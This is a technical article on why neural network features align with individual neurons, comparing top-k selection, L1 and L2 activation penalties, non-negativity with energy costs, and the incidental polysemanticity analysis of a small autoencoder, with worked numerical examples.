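In the earlier example of a single feature at an angle t from the nearer of two axes, winner-take-all by magnitude removes the smaller activation. This loses sin² t of the squared activation, which reaches one half at 45°. The L1 norm behaves differently near the axis:

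| Angle from the axis | Squared activation lost with k = 1 | Increase in L1 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1° | 0.03% | 1.7% |
| 10° | 3% | 16% |
| 30° | 25% | 37% |
| 45° | 50% | 41% |

Selection has little effect on a feature that is already close to an axis, whereas the L1 penalty rises most steeply there. A network trained with top-k could therefore have features that are slightly tilted before selection, which then removes their small components.

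### Lost activation and lost information

The next layer can sometimes compensate for what selection removes. In the rotated cat-and-dog network, the hidden vector is (3, −4) for a cat and (4, 3) for a dog. Winner-take-all by magnitude changes these to (0, −4) and (4, 0). Each vector loses 36% of its squared activation, but the two animals now activate separate neurons, even though neither vector was close to an axis before selection. Setting W₂ to (1.25, −2.5) therefore gives the correct outputs, 10 for a cat and 5 for a dog. Selection by value fails on this network because it gives (3, 0) and (4, 0). Both animals then activate only the first neuron, and no single weight can turn 3 into 10 and 4 into 5.

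It therefore matters whether one measures alignment before or after selection. With k = 1, the output always lies on an axis, regardless of training. Even an untrained layer would look aligned with its neuron axes after selection, because selection sets most of its entries to zero.

Wide layers can also compensate for mixing. Suppose one feature of strength 1 is active in a randomly rotated layer, and magnitude selection keeps a share s of its squared activation. Reading along the feature's original direction gives s, and dividing by s restores the correct strength. The other directions then have unwanted readings whose squares add up to (1 − s)/s. With 1,000 neurons and s = 0.28, a typical unwanted reading is 0.05, which a threshold in the next layer could remove. With 50 features active at once, the typical error grows to about 0.36, which is much harder to remove. An aligned layer with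 k = 50 would have no error in either case, so thorough mixing causes problems mainly when many features are active at once.

### When selection leaves features unaligned

The commutation proof covers every possible hidden vector, but a network only has to handle the vectors that its data produce. If two features are active at a time and k is 8, each can be spread over four neurons at no loss. More generally, the layer can be divided into groups of b neurons, with the features rotated freely within each group. If the number of active features is a, at most ab neurons are nonzero, so magnitude selection removes nothing when ab ≤ k. By contrast, spreading each feature evenly over four neurons would double an L1 penalty. Top-k forces features onto single neurons only when k is close to the number of features active at once, and nobody knows this number for a real network.

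A network can also avoid preferring a basis by adding a large constant to k neurons, which makes them win on every input. The next layer can subtract the constant. The layer then behaves like a linear layer with k neurons, and its features can rotate freely among them. The other neurons go unused, but nothing else is lost if the task needs no more than k dimensions.

Sparse autoencoders show a related change as k grows. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained them on 768-dimensional activations from GPT-2 small. From about k = 256, and especially at k = 512, some training runs produced many latents (the autoencoder's hidden neurons) that were active on a large share of inputs. They note that learning the k directions with the most variance may become competitive as k approaches the input dimension. In an autoencoder with 2,048 latents,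 k = 512 is a quarter of the layer's width but two-thirds of the input dimension, so comparing k with the width can overstate how strongly top-k selection favors some bases.

Top-k applied after a ReLU has no effect when fewer than k neurons are positive, because the activations it sets to zero are already zero. The layer is then an ordinary ReLU layer. In a layer of 1,000 neurons whose values before the ReLU are independent and symmetric about zero, about 500 are positive on each input, so k = 600 would almost never remove anything. Training can lower the number of positive neurons, so a value of k that removed activations at the start may later remove none. An experimenter can check this by counting the inputs on which selection removes a positive activation. Without the ReLU, selecting the k largest values would keep some negative activations whenever fewer than k were positive. Gao and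 colleagues included a ReLU in their code, but it made no visible difference to training because the k largest activations were almost always positive at reasonable values of k.

When more than k features are active, top-k selection discards some activation even if the axes are aligned with the features. Suppose a two-neuron layer has k = 1, and a cat and a dog each have strength 1 when present. Aligned axes lose nothing on a picture with one animal, but on a picture with both they lose 1 out of a total squared activation of 2. Diagonal axes lose 0.5 on a picture with one animal and nothing on a picture with both. Diagonal axes therefore lose less on average when more than a third of the non-empty pictures contain both animals, whereas the L1 penalty favors them only above 41%. If the animals appear independently and equally often, the one-third threshold is passed when each is in more than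 half of all pictures.

### Differences from an L1 penalty

Top-k closes the rescaling loophole without weight decay or normalisation, because shrinking every activation by the same factor changes neither which k neurons are selected nor their share of the squared activation. When Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty, they had to fix the lengths of the decoder's directions or modify the penalty. Fixing the lengths was optional with top-k, though it still improved reconstruction slightly.

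Selection also does not penalize the size of a winning neuron's activation, while the L1 penalty pulls every nonzero activation towards zero, even when the neuron is the right one to use. Gao and colleagues tested for this shrinkage by freezing a trained autoencoder's decoder and its choice of active latents, then adjusting only the latents' values to reduce the reconstruction error. In autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, the values tended to rise, as expected if the penalty had shrunk them. With top-k, the adjustments were smaller and not biased upwards.

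However, the scale of an individual neuron does matter, because one with large incoming weights wins more often and can displace neurons that carry more useful information.

Under top-k selection, whether a neuron stays active depends on the activations of other neurons. With k = 1, top-k keeps a neuron with activation 3 in the vector (3, 2, 1) but sets it to zero in (3, 4, 5). A zero can therefore mean that the feature was absent or that other neurons were more active. In their GPT-2 autoencoders, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a latent whose activation grew with position in the text, and they suspected that top-k was suppressing its lower values. They also think using exactly k latents on every token is probably suboptimal, since some tokens presumably need more than others. An L1 penalty lets the number of active neurons vary, and whether a neuron is active on a given input depends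 only on its own incoming weights and bias.

Selection is also discontinuous. As a feature in the two-neuron example rotates past 45°, the output jumps from (0.71, 0) to (0, 0.71). Gradient descent uses only the slope on one side of the jump, so the gradient doesn't reflect the jump itself. The L1 norm has a kink at zero but is continuous everywhere.

### Neurons that never win

If neuron i loses on some input, a small change in hᵢ doesn't affect the network's output, so the neuron's incoming weights get no gradient from that input. Its outgoing weights get none either, because their gradient is proportional to the neuron's output, which is zero. A neuron that loses on every input, called a dead neuron, therefore stops learning, and ordinary weight decay keeps shrinking its weights, which usually makes it even less likely to win.

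Makhzani and Frey (2013) report in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* that when k is small, the first few passes through the data assign individual hidden neurons to groups of training examples, much as k-means clustering does. These neurons continue to be selected and improved, while the others receive no updates.

A dead neuron can start winning again without changing its own weights if its rivals' activations fall, as *Compete to Compute* points out for neurons in the same block. But this is not enough in a large layer with a small k, where Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents when they took no countermeasures. A layer with that many dead neurons has far fewer usable axes than its width suggests, so it may have to put several features on one neuron.

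One remedy is to introduce sparsity gradually. Makhzani and Frey, aiming for k = 15 on images of handwritten digits, start at k = 100 and lower it steadily over the first half of training, so that every neuron has a good chance of winning early on. Takahashi and colleagues instead keep k fixed and have the layer output α times the full activations plus 1 − α times the selected ones, with α falling from 1 to 0 over the first 20% of training. While α is positive, losing neurons still receive some gradient. The researchers introduced this blend mainly for stability and convergence, and report that convergence improved greatly. Both schedules let features form while selection is still weak, so the features could settle on tilted directions before selection pushes them towards the axes.

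Resampling gives dead neurons new random weights. Korznikov and colleagues did this every 1,000 steps for any neuron active on fewer than five in a million inputs. Even so, 3.5% of the neurons in their main model were dead at the end of training. Doubling the width at the same k raised that share to 22.9%, and increasing k to 16 in the wider model lowered it to 15.7%.

Gao and colleagues combined two other methods. They started each latent with its incoming weights parallel to its outgoing ones, and they added an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct the error left by the active latents. The auxiliary loss added about 10% to the computation. In their largest autoencoder, with 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

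Keeping neurons alive can also reduce interpretability. The weight-sparse models used a different safeguard, which required each neuron to have at least four nonzero weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* raises the possibility that this minimum preserves irrelevant neurons and makes a random sample of neurons look less monosemantic. Resampling or an auxiliary loss could have the same effect, since a neuron that wasn't useful during training may, once revived, respond to unrelated inputs that other neurons don't handle.

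## Non-negative activations with an energy cost as a rival explanation

If a ReLU network trained with an L1 penalty has neuron-aligned features, the L1 penalty may not be the cause. The ReLU also makes every activation non-negative, which could explain the alignment just as well. In the earlier cat-and-dog example with 90% empty pictures, the average L1 norm was 4.3 for the rotated ReLU network and 0.5 for the aligned one. If we replace the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, the average sum of squared activations, the penalty is 18.1 for the rotated network and 2.5 for the aligned one. The L2 penalty therefore favours alignment too, even though rotating a vector never changes its sum of squares.

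### What it costs to keep a mixed neuron non-negative

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, explain how this happens. They treat the sum of squares as an energy cost, by analogy with the energy brain cells use to fire. Their features are factors, which are quantities that vary over a range, such as an object's position.

Suppose two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, are each spread uniformly between −1 and 1, so that each has variance 1/3. In a linear layer that represents both at unit length, the average sum of squared activations is 2/3 for every rotation. If the activations must be non-negative, the neuron aligned with e₁ needs an offset of 1, which makes its activation e₁ + 1 and its average square 1/3 + 1² = 1.33. The same holds for e₂, so the average sum of squares for the two aligned neurons is 2.67.

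A rotated layer could instead have the neurons 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂ and −0.6e₁ + 0.8e₂. Each can fall to −1.4, so each needs an offset of 1.4 to stay non-negative. The average square rises to 1/3 + 1.4² = 2.29 per neuron, or 4.59 in total. The variances are still 1/3, so the increase comes entirely from the larger offsets.

In general, a neuron with weights m₁, m₂, … on independent factors that range from −a to a needs an offset of a(|m₁| + |m₂| + …). This offset is proportional to the L1 norm of the weights, even though the penalty on the activations is L2. The cost therefore has a kink at the axes, as the L1 penalty does. In the two-factor example, rotating by an angle t between 0° and 90° adds 2 sin 2t to the cost, so the first degree of rotation raises the cost by 2.6%.

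For any number of neurons and factors, the lowest possible energy cost is

(1 + a²/σ²)C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |mⱼₖ||mⱼₗ|,

where σ² is the variance of each factor, C is the total variance of the neurons and mⱼₖ is neuron j's weight on factor k. Whittington and colleagues hold C fixed, which closes the rescaling loophole. The first term is then constant, and the second reaches zero only if no neuron mixes two factors.

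This theorem guarantees that the neurons are monosemantic, but it doesn't guarantee that the layer represents every factor, because one neuron carrying one factor could supply all of C. A second theorem instead fixes the size of the output weights and requires the layer to reproduce data in which the factors are mixed along orthogonal directions of equal length. To reproduce such data, the layer must represent every factor.

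Neither theorem guarantees that features align with neurons if there are spare neurons. The neurons 0.8e₁ + 0.8 and 0.6e₁ + 0.6 together have the same energy cost as the single neuron e₁ + 1, but they represent e₁ along a direction between two neuron axes. The L1 penalty is 1.4 times as large for the pair as for the single neuron, so duplicate neurons for the same factor would be a clue that the energy cost was responsible.

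### How a ReLU layer can avoid the offset

The second theorem originally lacked the assumption that each activation is a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues add it in a corrected version of the paper and give a counterexample to the theorem without it. The counterexample encodes the two uniform factors with four neurons, ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), where u and v are the factors on axes rotated by 45°. The next layer recovers u by subtracting the second activation from the first, and v in the same way, so no neuron needs an offset. The energy cost is 2/3, half that of the best linear code with output weights of the same size, yet every neuron responds to both factors.

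This construction works at any angle, not just 45°. Since ReLU(u)² + ReLU(−u)² equals u², the four squared activations sum to the squared length of the vector (u, v), which is the same for every rotation. The aligned version therefore also has an L2 penalty of 2/3, so L2 again doesn't favor either version. The L1 penalty does differ between them, because ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u) equals |u|. The four neurons therefore have the same L1 norm as a linear layer with activations u and v, which changes with rotation.

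The cat-and-dog network can use the same trick with one extra neuron. Its first rotated activation is never negative, so only the second needs a pair of neurons. A cat gives (3, 0, 4), a dog gives (4, 3, 0) and an empty picture gives zeros. The output weights (2, −1, 1) make every output correct, including when a picture has both animals.

| Hidden layer | L2 cost, aligned | L2 cost, rotated | L1 cost, aligned | L1 cost, rotated |
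|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, two neurons | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| ReLU, two neurons and an offset | 2.5 | 18.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| ReLU, three neurons, no offset | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

So the energy explanation is strong when a ReLU layer represents mixed features with offsets, but weak when the layer has enough neurons to use opposite pairs. Weight decay still disfavours the three-neuron version, whose squared weights add up to 81 rather than 55. It is hard to guess which kind of code a large trained network would use, so it is better to test the L2 penalty than to rely on either theorem.

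### Whether the extreme values occur together

The offset argument assumed independent factors, but the size of the offset depends only on the lowest values the factors take together. A neuron with activation s₁ + s₂ needs an offset of 2 if both factors can be −1 at once, and a smaller one if they never are.

Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, turned this into an exact condition for linear autoencoders with non-negative activations and an L2 cost on activations and weights. Suppose the factors have mean zero, bⱼ is the offset that factor j needs on a neuron of its own with weight 1, and b(w) is the offset for a neuron with weights w. The best code gives each neuron at most one factor if and only if, for every mixture w of two or more factors,

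b(w)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ wⱼ²bⱼ²,

where ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average product of two factors. (If a factor's range is lopsided, bⱼ uses whichever sign of the factor needs the smaller offset.) The strength of the weight penalty doesn't appear in the condition.

With two uncorrelated factors between −1 and 1 and w = (1, 1), the right-hand side is 2. If the factors reach −1 together, the left-hand side is 4 and separate neurons use less energy. If their lowest sum is −1.2, the left-hand side is 1.44 and mixing the factors uses less energy. The two options are equal when the lowest sum is about −1.41.

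The condition holds when all combinations of extreme values occur, even if the factors are strongly correlated. Only the combinations with at least one factor at its minimum matter. For two features that are usually absent, these are the inputs that contain neither feature or only one, which are also the most common inputs. The rival explanation therefore applies to sparse features, where people would expect L1 to help.

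Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which deleting one point changed the best code from separate to mixed. Across many other generated datasets, their condition predicted which codes would mix, but a measure of statistical dependence between the factors did not.

They also trained a nonlinear network on images with one lit pixel. It had to report which region contained the pixel and where in that region it was, each as a number from 1 to 9. With a ReLU and penalties on activations and weights, different hidden neurons encoded the two numbers when the numbers were independent. Without those constraints, the neurons mixed them. Removing more of the corner combinations, where both numbers are near 1 or 9, from the data increased mixing, whereas removing the diagonal caused none. At the same level of statistical dependence, correlations that kept every corner caused less mixing than removing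 corners did. A nonlinear autoencoder and an image model showed the same pattern.

In another experiment, recurrent networks (which carry activations from one time step to the next) tracked an agent's position and its displacement from a reward. Each room had its reward either in a random place or in one of two fixed places. The networks represented position and displacement on separate neurons unless every room used the fixed places, which made some combinations of position and displacement impossible.

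The theory requires perfect reconstruction, so in principle one very rare input can determine the code. Dorrell and colleagues show that this can fail when reconstruction is imperfect, using four points at the corners of a square, one of which has a probability of 0.01. The network keeps the factors separate under a heavy penalty on reconstruction errors, but under a lighter penalty it mixes them and reconstructs the rare point with some error.

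They extend the result for factors with independent ranges to every p-norm with p above 1. For L1, their proof guarantees only that splitting a mixed neuron doesn't raise the activation cost. For example, the neuron 0.8e₁ + 0.6e₂ + 1.4 has a mean activation of 1.4, which is also the total for the neurons 0.8e₁ + 0.8 and 0.6e₂ + 0.6. But splitting both neurons of the rotated layer leaves each factor on two neurons, and moving each factor onto a single neuron lowers the total mean activation from 2.8 to 2. L1 therefore also favours alignment in this example, so an experiment that used only L1 could not distinguish the two explanations.

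### Non-negativity without an activation penalty

Contrastive learning, without an explicit penalty on activations, trains a network to give similar output vectors to two altered versions of the same image and dissimilar vectors to different images. The usual losses depend only on inner products between output vectors, so rotating all the outputs by the same rotation doesn't change the loss. *CCAR* (2026) points out that the supervised version, which uses labels to decide which images belong together, has the same symmetry.

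*Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) broke this symmetry by putting a ReLU on the output. Two non-negative vectors are orthogonal only if no neuron is active in both. Apart from swapping the axes, any rotation of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore gives one of them a negative entry. The loss pushes the vectors of different images towards orthogonality, which has much the same effect as an activation penalty.

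Non-negativity doesn't always fix the axes. For example, the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4) can rotate together by up to 36.9° in either direction and stay non-negative. Wang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique, apart from reordering and rescaling the neurons, if the data fall into hidden classes and each class has at least one example that belongs to no other class. They also assume that the two versions of an image are independent draws from the same class.

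In their experiments, about 90% of the outputs were zero for each image, while ordinary contrastive learning produced almost no zeros. On a subset of ImageNet, they also estimated how much information about the image each neuron carried that the other neurons did not. For the 100 highest-scoring neurons, the average score, multiplied by 100, rose from 0.69 to 3.87. Across all neurons it rose only from 0.47 to 0.48, so the gain was confined to some of the axes.

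Wang and colleagues then trained a linear classifier on only 512 of the 2,048 outputs. With the ReLU, the 512 outputs with the highest average activation gave 68.9% accuracy, the same as all 2,048, while a random 512 gave 64.3%. Without the ReLU during training, the same two selections gave 66.5% and 66.2%, so it hardly mattered which outputs they kept. This is good evidence that non-negativity made some outputs more useful than others, though a useful output can still respond to several features. Some outputs may also have been dead, since 86 of 512 in one of their networks were zero on every image.

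### Separating L1 from non-negativity

If adding an L1 penalty to a ReLU network improves alignment, this shows that an activation penalty helps. Crediting L1 in particular also requires testing an L2 penalty on the same ReLU network and an L1 penalty on a linear hidden layer.

If L2 produces as much alignment as L1 in the ReLU network, non-negativity and a generic activation cost are enough to explain the result. If L1 produces more, the difference is evidence that L1 itself contributes. The linear layer tests whether L1 can align features when activations can be negative. If it can't, the effect in the ReLU network probably depends on offsets. A linear layer with an L2 penalty is a useful extra control, since any alignment there would have to come from something other than L1 or non-negativity, such as Adam.

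The L1 and L2 networks need the same width, because spare neurons allow opposite pairs and duplicates. Their penalties also need comparable strength, which could be set by tuning each λ until both networks reach the same task loss. Equal values of λ would not make the penalties comparable, because the L1 penalty grows in proportion to the activations and the L2 penalty grows with their square. Removing the ReLU also changes what the network can compute, so the linear version needs a task it can still solve, perhaps with the help of nonlinear layers elsewhere in the network.

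Top-k has the same problem when it follows a ReLU. Selecting by magnitude without a ReLU can keep negative activations, so comparing the two would show how much non-negativity contributes.

Whittington and colleagues ran parts of this comparison. Their model of rodent navigation developed separate neurons for places and objects when it used a ReLU, but only neurons that mixed the two when it didn't. They also tried a sparsity penalty in a linear network with six independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1. The penalty failed to separate the factors at any strength they tried, whereas non-negativity with an energy cost succeeded. Their conclusion that sparsity does not promote disentanglement is too broad, because an L1 penalty should separate rare features, even though it favours mixing uniform factors, as the earlier table shows.

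Their experiment with categories fits this. They trained an autoencoder with ten hidden neurons on six categories, with only one present at a time. Different neurons came to represent different categories both with the L1 penalty and with the combination of non-negativity and energy costs. The most informative test of L1 would therefore use rare features in a linear hidden layer, where the L1 penalty favours alignment and non-negativity cannot contribute.

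## How a neuron wins a feature in training, and why it may win two

*Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) studies a small network that comes close to this test. Its features are rare, its hidden layer is linear, and its loss includes an L1 penalty on the activations. Each feature ends up on a single neuron, but some neurons end up with two features, even when there are several times as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity because it results from the random starting weights and isn't necessary for a low loss. The later version, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, adds that noise in the neurons can cause it.

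### The model

The network is an autoencoder with n inputs, m hidden neurons and n outputs. Each input position represents a feature. Each training input has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, so exactly one feature is present at a time. Feature i produces the hidden activations Wᵢ = (Wᵢ₁, …, Wᵢₘ), which are row i of the weight matrix W and are called the feature's encoding. The decoder uses the same weights and there are no biases, so when feature i is present, output j is ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ). Elhage and colleagues used a similar network in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but without the L1 penalty.

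The reconstruction is perfect if every encoding has length 1 and no two encodings have a positive inner product. With ‖Wᵢ‖ for the length of an encoding and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ for its L1 norm, the loss is

L = Σᵢ [ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ‖Wᵢ‖₁ ].

Rotating all the encodings together doesn't change their lengths or inner products, and the ReLU acts on the outputs, not the hidden neurons. The L1 term is therefore the only part of the loss that depends on the choice of hidden axes. Because both layers use the same weights, the network also can't reduce the L1 term by shrinking the hidden activations and enlarging the output weights to compensate.

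### From many neurons to one

Gradient descent changes each nonzero weight at the rate

dWᵢₖ/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)Wᵢₖ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)Wⱼₖ − λ sign(Wᵢₖ),

where t is training time. (This leaves out a factor of 4 in the first two terms, which only changes the units of λ and t.) The first term lengthens any encoding shorter than 1. The second pushes apart encodings that point in similar directions, and the third pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same speed.

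The weights start as independent Gaussian values with mean zero and a standard deviation of order 1/√m, so an encoding's initial length doesn't depend much on the number of neurons. If m is much larger than n, the encodings start out nearly orthogonal. The positive inner products that remain then shrink exponentially, so the second term can be ignored for now. The other two give

d|Wᵢₖ|/dt = (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)(|Wᵢₖ| − θ), with θ = λ/(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²).

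Weights larger than θ in absolute value grow and smaller ones shrink, because the first term is proportional to the weight and the L1 pull is not. Suppose a feature has weights of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 on three neurons and λ is 0.05. The squared length of its encoding is 0.9, so θ is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The first weight grows at a rate of 0.02, the second does not change, and the third shrinks at a rate of 0.01. The encoding is getting longer, which raises θ, so the second weight soon starts to shrink as well.

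Subtracting the equations for two weights shows that the gap between their absolute values grows at the relative rate 1 − ‖Wᵢ‖². Their order therefore never changes, and the neuron with the largest starting weight ends up with the feature. Two weights that started equal would stay equal, but random starting values make an equal start very unlikely. Lecomte and colleagues call this a winner-take-all dynamic. It happens during training, whereas winner-take-all selection picks a winner on each input.

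The length of an encoding changes slowly compared with how its weight is distributed over the neurons. The squared length changes at the rate 2[(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)‖Wᵢ‖² − λ‖Wᵢ‖₁]. Setting this to zero, with the length close to 1, gives

1 − ‖Wᵢ‖² ≈ λ‖Wᵢ‖₁, and so θ ≈ 1/‖Wᵢ‖₁.

If r weights of similar size are still nonzero, each is about 1/√r and the L1 norm is about √r. The threshold is also about 1/√r, so it stays close to the typical size of the surviving weights and rises as they become fewer. The gaps between these weights grow at the relative rate λ√r, so eliminating a given fraction of them takes time of order 1/(λ√r). Each fourfold reduction in r therefore takes twice as long as the one before. The last few eliminations take most of the time, and the whole process takes time of order 1/λ.

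At intermediate times, the number of surviving weights is roughly 1/(λt)². Lecomte and colleagues ran a simulation with m = 100,000 and λ = 0.00001. With these values, and all unknown constants set to 1, the formula predicts 10,000 surviving weights at t = 1,000, 100 at t = 10,000 and one at t = 100,000. If the penalty is too strong, with λ much above 1/√m, θ starts out above nearly all the weights and the feature disappears from every neuron.

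### Two features on one neuron

Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. The outcome then depends on the signs of the two weights.

If the two weights have the same sign, the encodings have a positive inner product, and each feature partly activates the other's output. Two positive weights a and b on the shared neuron then shrink at the rates ab² and a²b. The smaller weight shrinks proportionally faster and usually drops out first, although both can drop out. A feature whose weight drops out has to be encoded by another neuron.

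If the weights have opposite signs, their inner product is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so neither feature interferes with the other. The first feature can end up with weight 1 and the second with weight −1. The neuron's activation is then 1 when the first feature is present and −1 when the second is, and the outputs are correct in both cases. *Incidental polysemanticity* calls this a benign collision, but it is benign only for the loss, since anyone interpreting the neuron still finds two unrelated features on it.

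Moving one of the two features to an unused neuron would not lower the loss, since each encoding has an L1 norm of 1 either way. Rotating it there gradually would raise its L1 norm to 1.41 halfway through. So the penalty that aligns features with neurons also keeps both features on the same neuron.

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair starts on the same neuron with probability 1/m and has opposite signs half the time, so about n²/(4m) neurons should end up polysemantic.

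Another way of counting gives the same number and also covers the features that lose a neuron and move on. Each neuron has two places, one positive and one negative. If the n features end up in different places, chosen at random from the 2m available, each place is filled with probability n/2m. Both places of a given neuron are then filled with probability close to (n/2m)², and multiplying by m gives n²/4m. For 256 features, this gives:

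| Neurons | Neurons with two features | Features that share a neuron | Unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 | 784 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8 | 3,844 |
| 16,384 | 1 | 2 | 16,129 |

Lecomte and colleagues trained the network with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons fell in inverse proportion to the number of neurons, as predicted, and the factor of 1/4 was fairly accurate. The researchers could not prove that the largest starting weight stays ahead when all three terms act together, so this experiment is better evidence for the count than the theory is.

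Katta, a commenter on the post, asked whether the features were really aligned with the neurons. Lecomte replied that every weight in these experiments was either 0 or close to 1 or −1. The network is therefore a clear example of features that align fully with neurons even though not all the neurons are monosemantic.

The usual explanation of polysemanticity is a shortage of neurons. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much of a dimension a feature has to itself by its capacity,

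Cᵢ = (Wᵢ · Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)².

The sum includes j = i, so a feature orthogonal to all the others has a capacity of 1. In their toy model, which has fewer neurons than features, loss is lowest when the most important features get a dimension each, less important ones share, and the least important get none. In Lecomte's network, two features that point in opposite directions along one neuron have a capacity of 1/2 each, even if 784 other neurons are unused. Giving them more capacity would not lower the loss, so training does not push toward it.

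Adding neurons is also a much less efficient remedy for incidental polysemanticity than for polysemanticity caused by a shortage of neurons. With n features, n neurons are enough to end a shortage, but it takes about n²/4 to reduce the expected number of accidentally shared neurons to one. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) uses a similar quadratic width in a proof about sparse autoencoders, assuming at least n² neurons so that, with high probability, each feature starts with a neuron of its own.

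Changing the course of training may take less compute. Lecomte and colleagues suggest duplicating a neuron that two features share, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and continuing to train. If the noise is independent for the two features, they should end up on different copies about half the time, so several rounds might be necessary. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports that initialization can matter as much as the L1 penalty. Toy networks trained without L1, but with biases that started out negative on average, were about as monosemantic as the best network trained with L1 and had a lower loss. An L1 penalty that was too weak led to more polysemantic solutions, and one that was too strong made the networks worse at the task.

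### When features occur together

Another reader objected that the result probably depends on two features never occurring on the same input in the data. If both features of a shared neuron were present, their activations would cancel and both outputs would be zero. The reader predicted much less polysemanticity if features sometimes occurred together, and probably none if this happened often enough and training ran long enough.

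Lecomte agreed that the result depends on this assumption but thought it fairly realistic, since most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. He expected the winner-take-all dynamic to dominate in most cases. The reader found this plausible, and both wanted to see how the number of shared neurons changes as features occur together more often.

Suppose two features share a neuron, and one of them tilts by a small angle t towards an unused neuron. The L1 penalty rises in proportion to t, but the error on inputs with both features falls only in proportion to t². The first step away from the shared neuron therefore always raises the loss, so a collision that has already formed can survive even if the features sometimes occur together. But if the penalty weight λ is small, the barrier is low, and noise in training could carry the network over it. Inputs with both features could also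 separate them earlier, before either has settled on a neuron.

Making features occur together more often might reduce incidental polysemanticity at first but increase another kind later. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, an L1 penalty favoured diagonal axes when most non-empty pictures contained both animals. For sparse autoencoders, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that a high probability of features occurring together itself causes polysemanticity.

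The reader also asked why the demonstration needs an L1 penalty, since two features can also share a neuron without one. The reader expected that every neuron would then respond to many features. Lecomte agreed that, without the penalty, every neuron would have a nonzero weight for every feature. But the loss would require only that the encodings be at least 90° apart, and the hidden layer would be rotationally symmetric, so counting polysemantic neurons would be meaningless because no axes would be special.

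A more serious limitation is the linear hidden layer. The two features share a neuron by using positive and negative activations, which a ReLU would not allow. Top-k selection by value rarely lets negative activations through either, although selection by magnitude does. The formula n²/4m therefore doesn't apply to most networks trained with an L1 penalty. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that sharing could also be harmless when two features occur in different contexts and the rest of the network can use the context to tell them apart. This could happen with a ReLU too, but the experiment with 256 features doesn't test it.

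### Why the loss may favour sharing

In Lecomte's network, features come to share a neuron by accident, and this doesn't raise the loss. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards Monosemanticity* that in language models, sharing can lower the loss, even if only one neuron is active at a time. They tried several ways of making activations sparse during training, the most extreme of which left a single nonzero entry in each activation vector. This removed superposition, but individual neurons were still polysemantic.

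Their explanation starts with a network that has one neuron, which is either on or off. Each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D, and each feature is followed by its own next token (a word or piece of a word). Language models usually train on cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts A's token with certainty when it is on and splits its prediction equally among the other three tokens when it is off. The loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two tokens. The loss is then ln 2, or 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss.

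Bricken and colleagues add that mean squared error doesn't necessarily have this effect and can even favour monosemantic neurons if some features matter more than others. Their example shows both possibilities if we use the squared error, summed over the four token probabilities, and then make A more common:

| Feature frequencies | Neuron is on for | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
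| 25% each | A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 25% each | A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A 40%, others 20% | A | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| A 40%, others 20% | A and B | 0.66 | 0.47 |

The tie in the cross-entropy column occurs because, in this example, the neuron lowers the cross-entropy by exactly the entropy of its own state, −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), where q is the fraction of inputs on which it is on. This entropy is the same at 40% as at 60%, and it is highest at q = ½. A neuron for a single feature that is present on half the inputs would therefore be ideal. But if a hundred mutually exclusive features each occur on 1% of inputs, the best single neuron is on for fifty of those features.

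The same reasoning applies to a wide layer in which exactly one neuron is on. With 1,000 equally common, mutually exclusive features and 100 neurons, assigning ten features to each neuron gives a loss of ln 10, or 2.3. Assigning one feature to each of 99 neurons and the other 901 to the last neuron gives a loss of 6.1. With 1,000 neurons, every feature could have its own neuron and the loss could be zero. This argument therefore explains sharing only when there are more features than neurons, although accidental sharing can also occur when there are enough neurons for every feature.

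Allowing the neuron to take more than two values makes the problem worse. Suppose its activation h is 0, 1, 2 or 3 for A, B, C and D, and we number their correct tokens in the same order. The next layer can give token i the score c(2ih − i²), which is linear in h. The correct token's score is then higher than any other by at least c. When the network turns these scores into probabilities, a large c brings the loss close to zero, even though all four features share one neuron. Weight decay would penalize a large c, but keeping only one neuron active would not.

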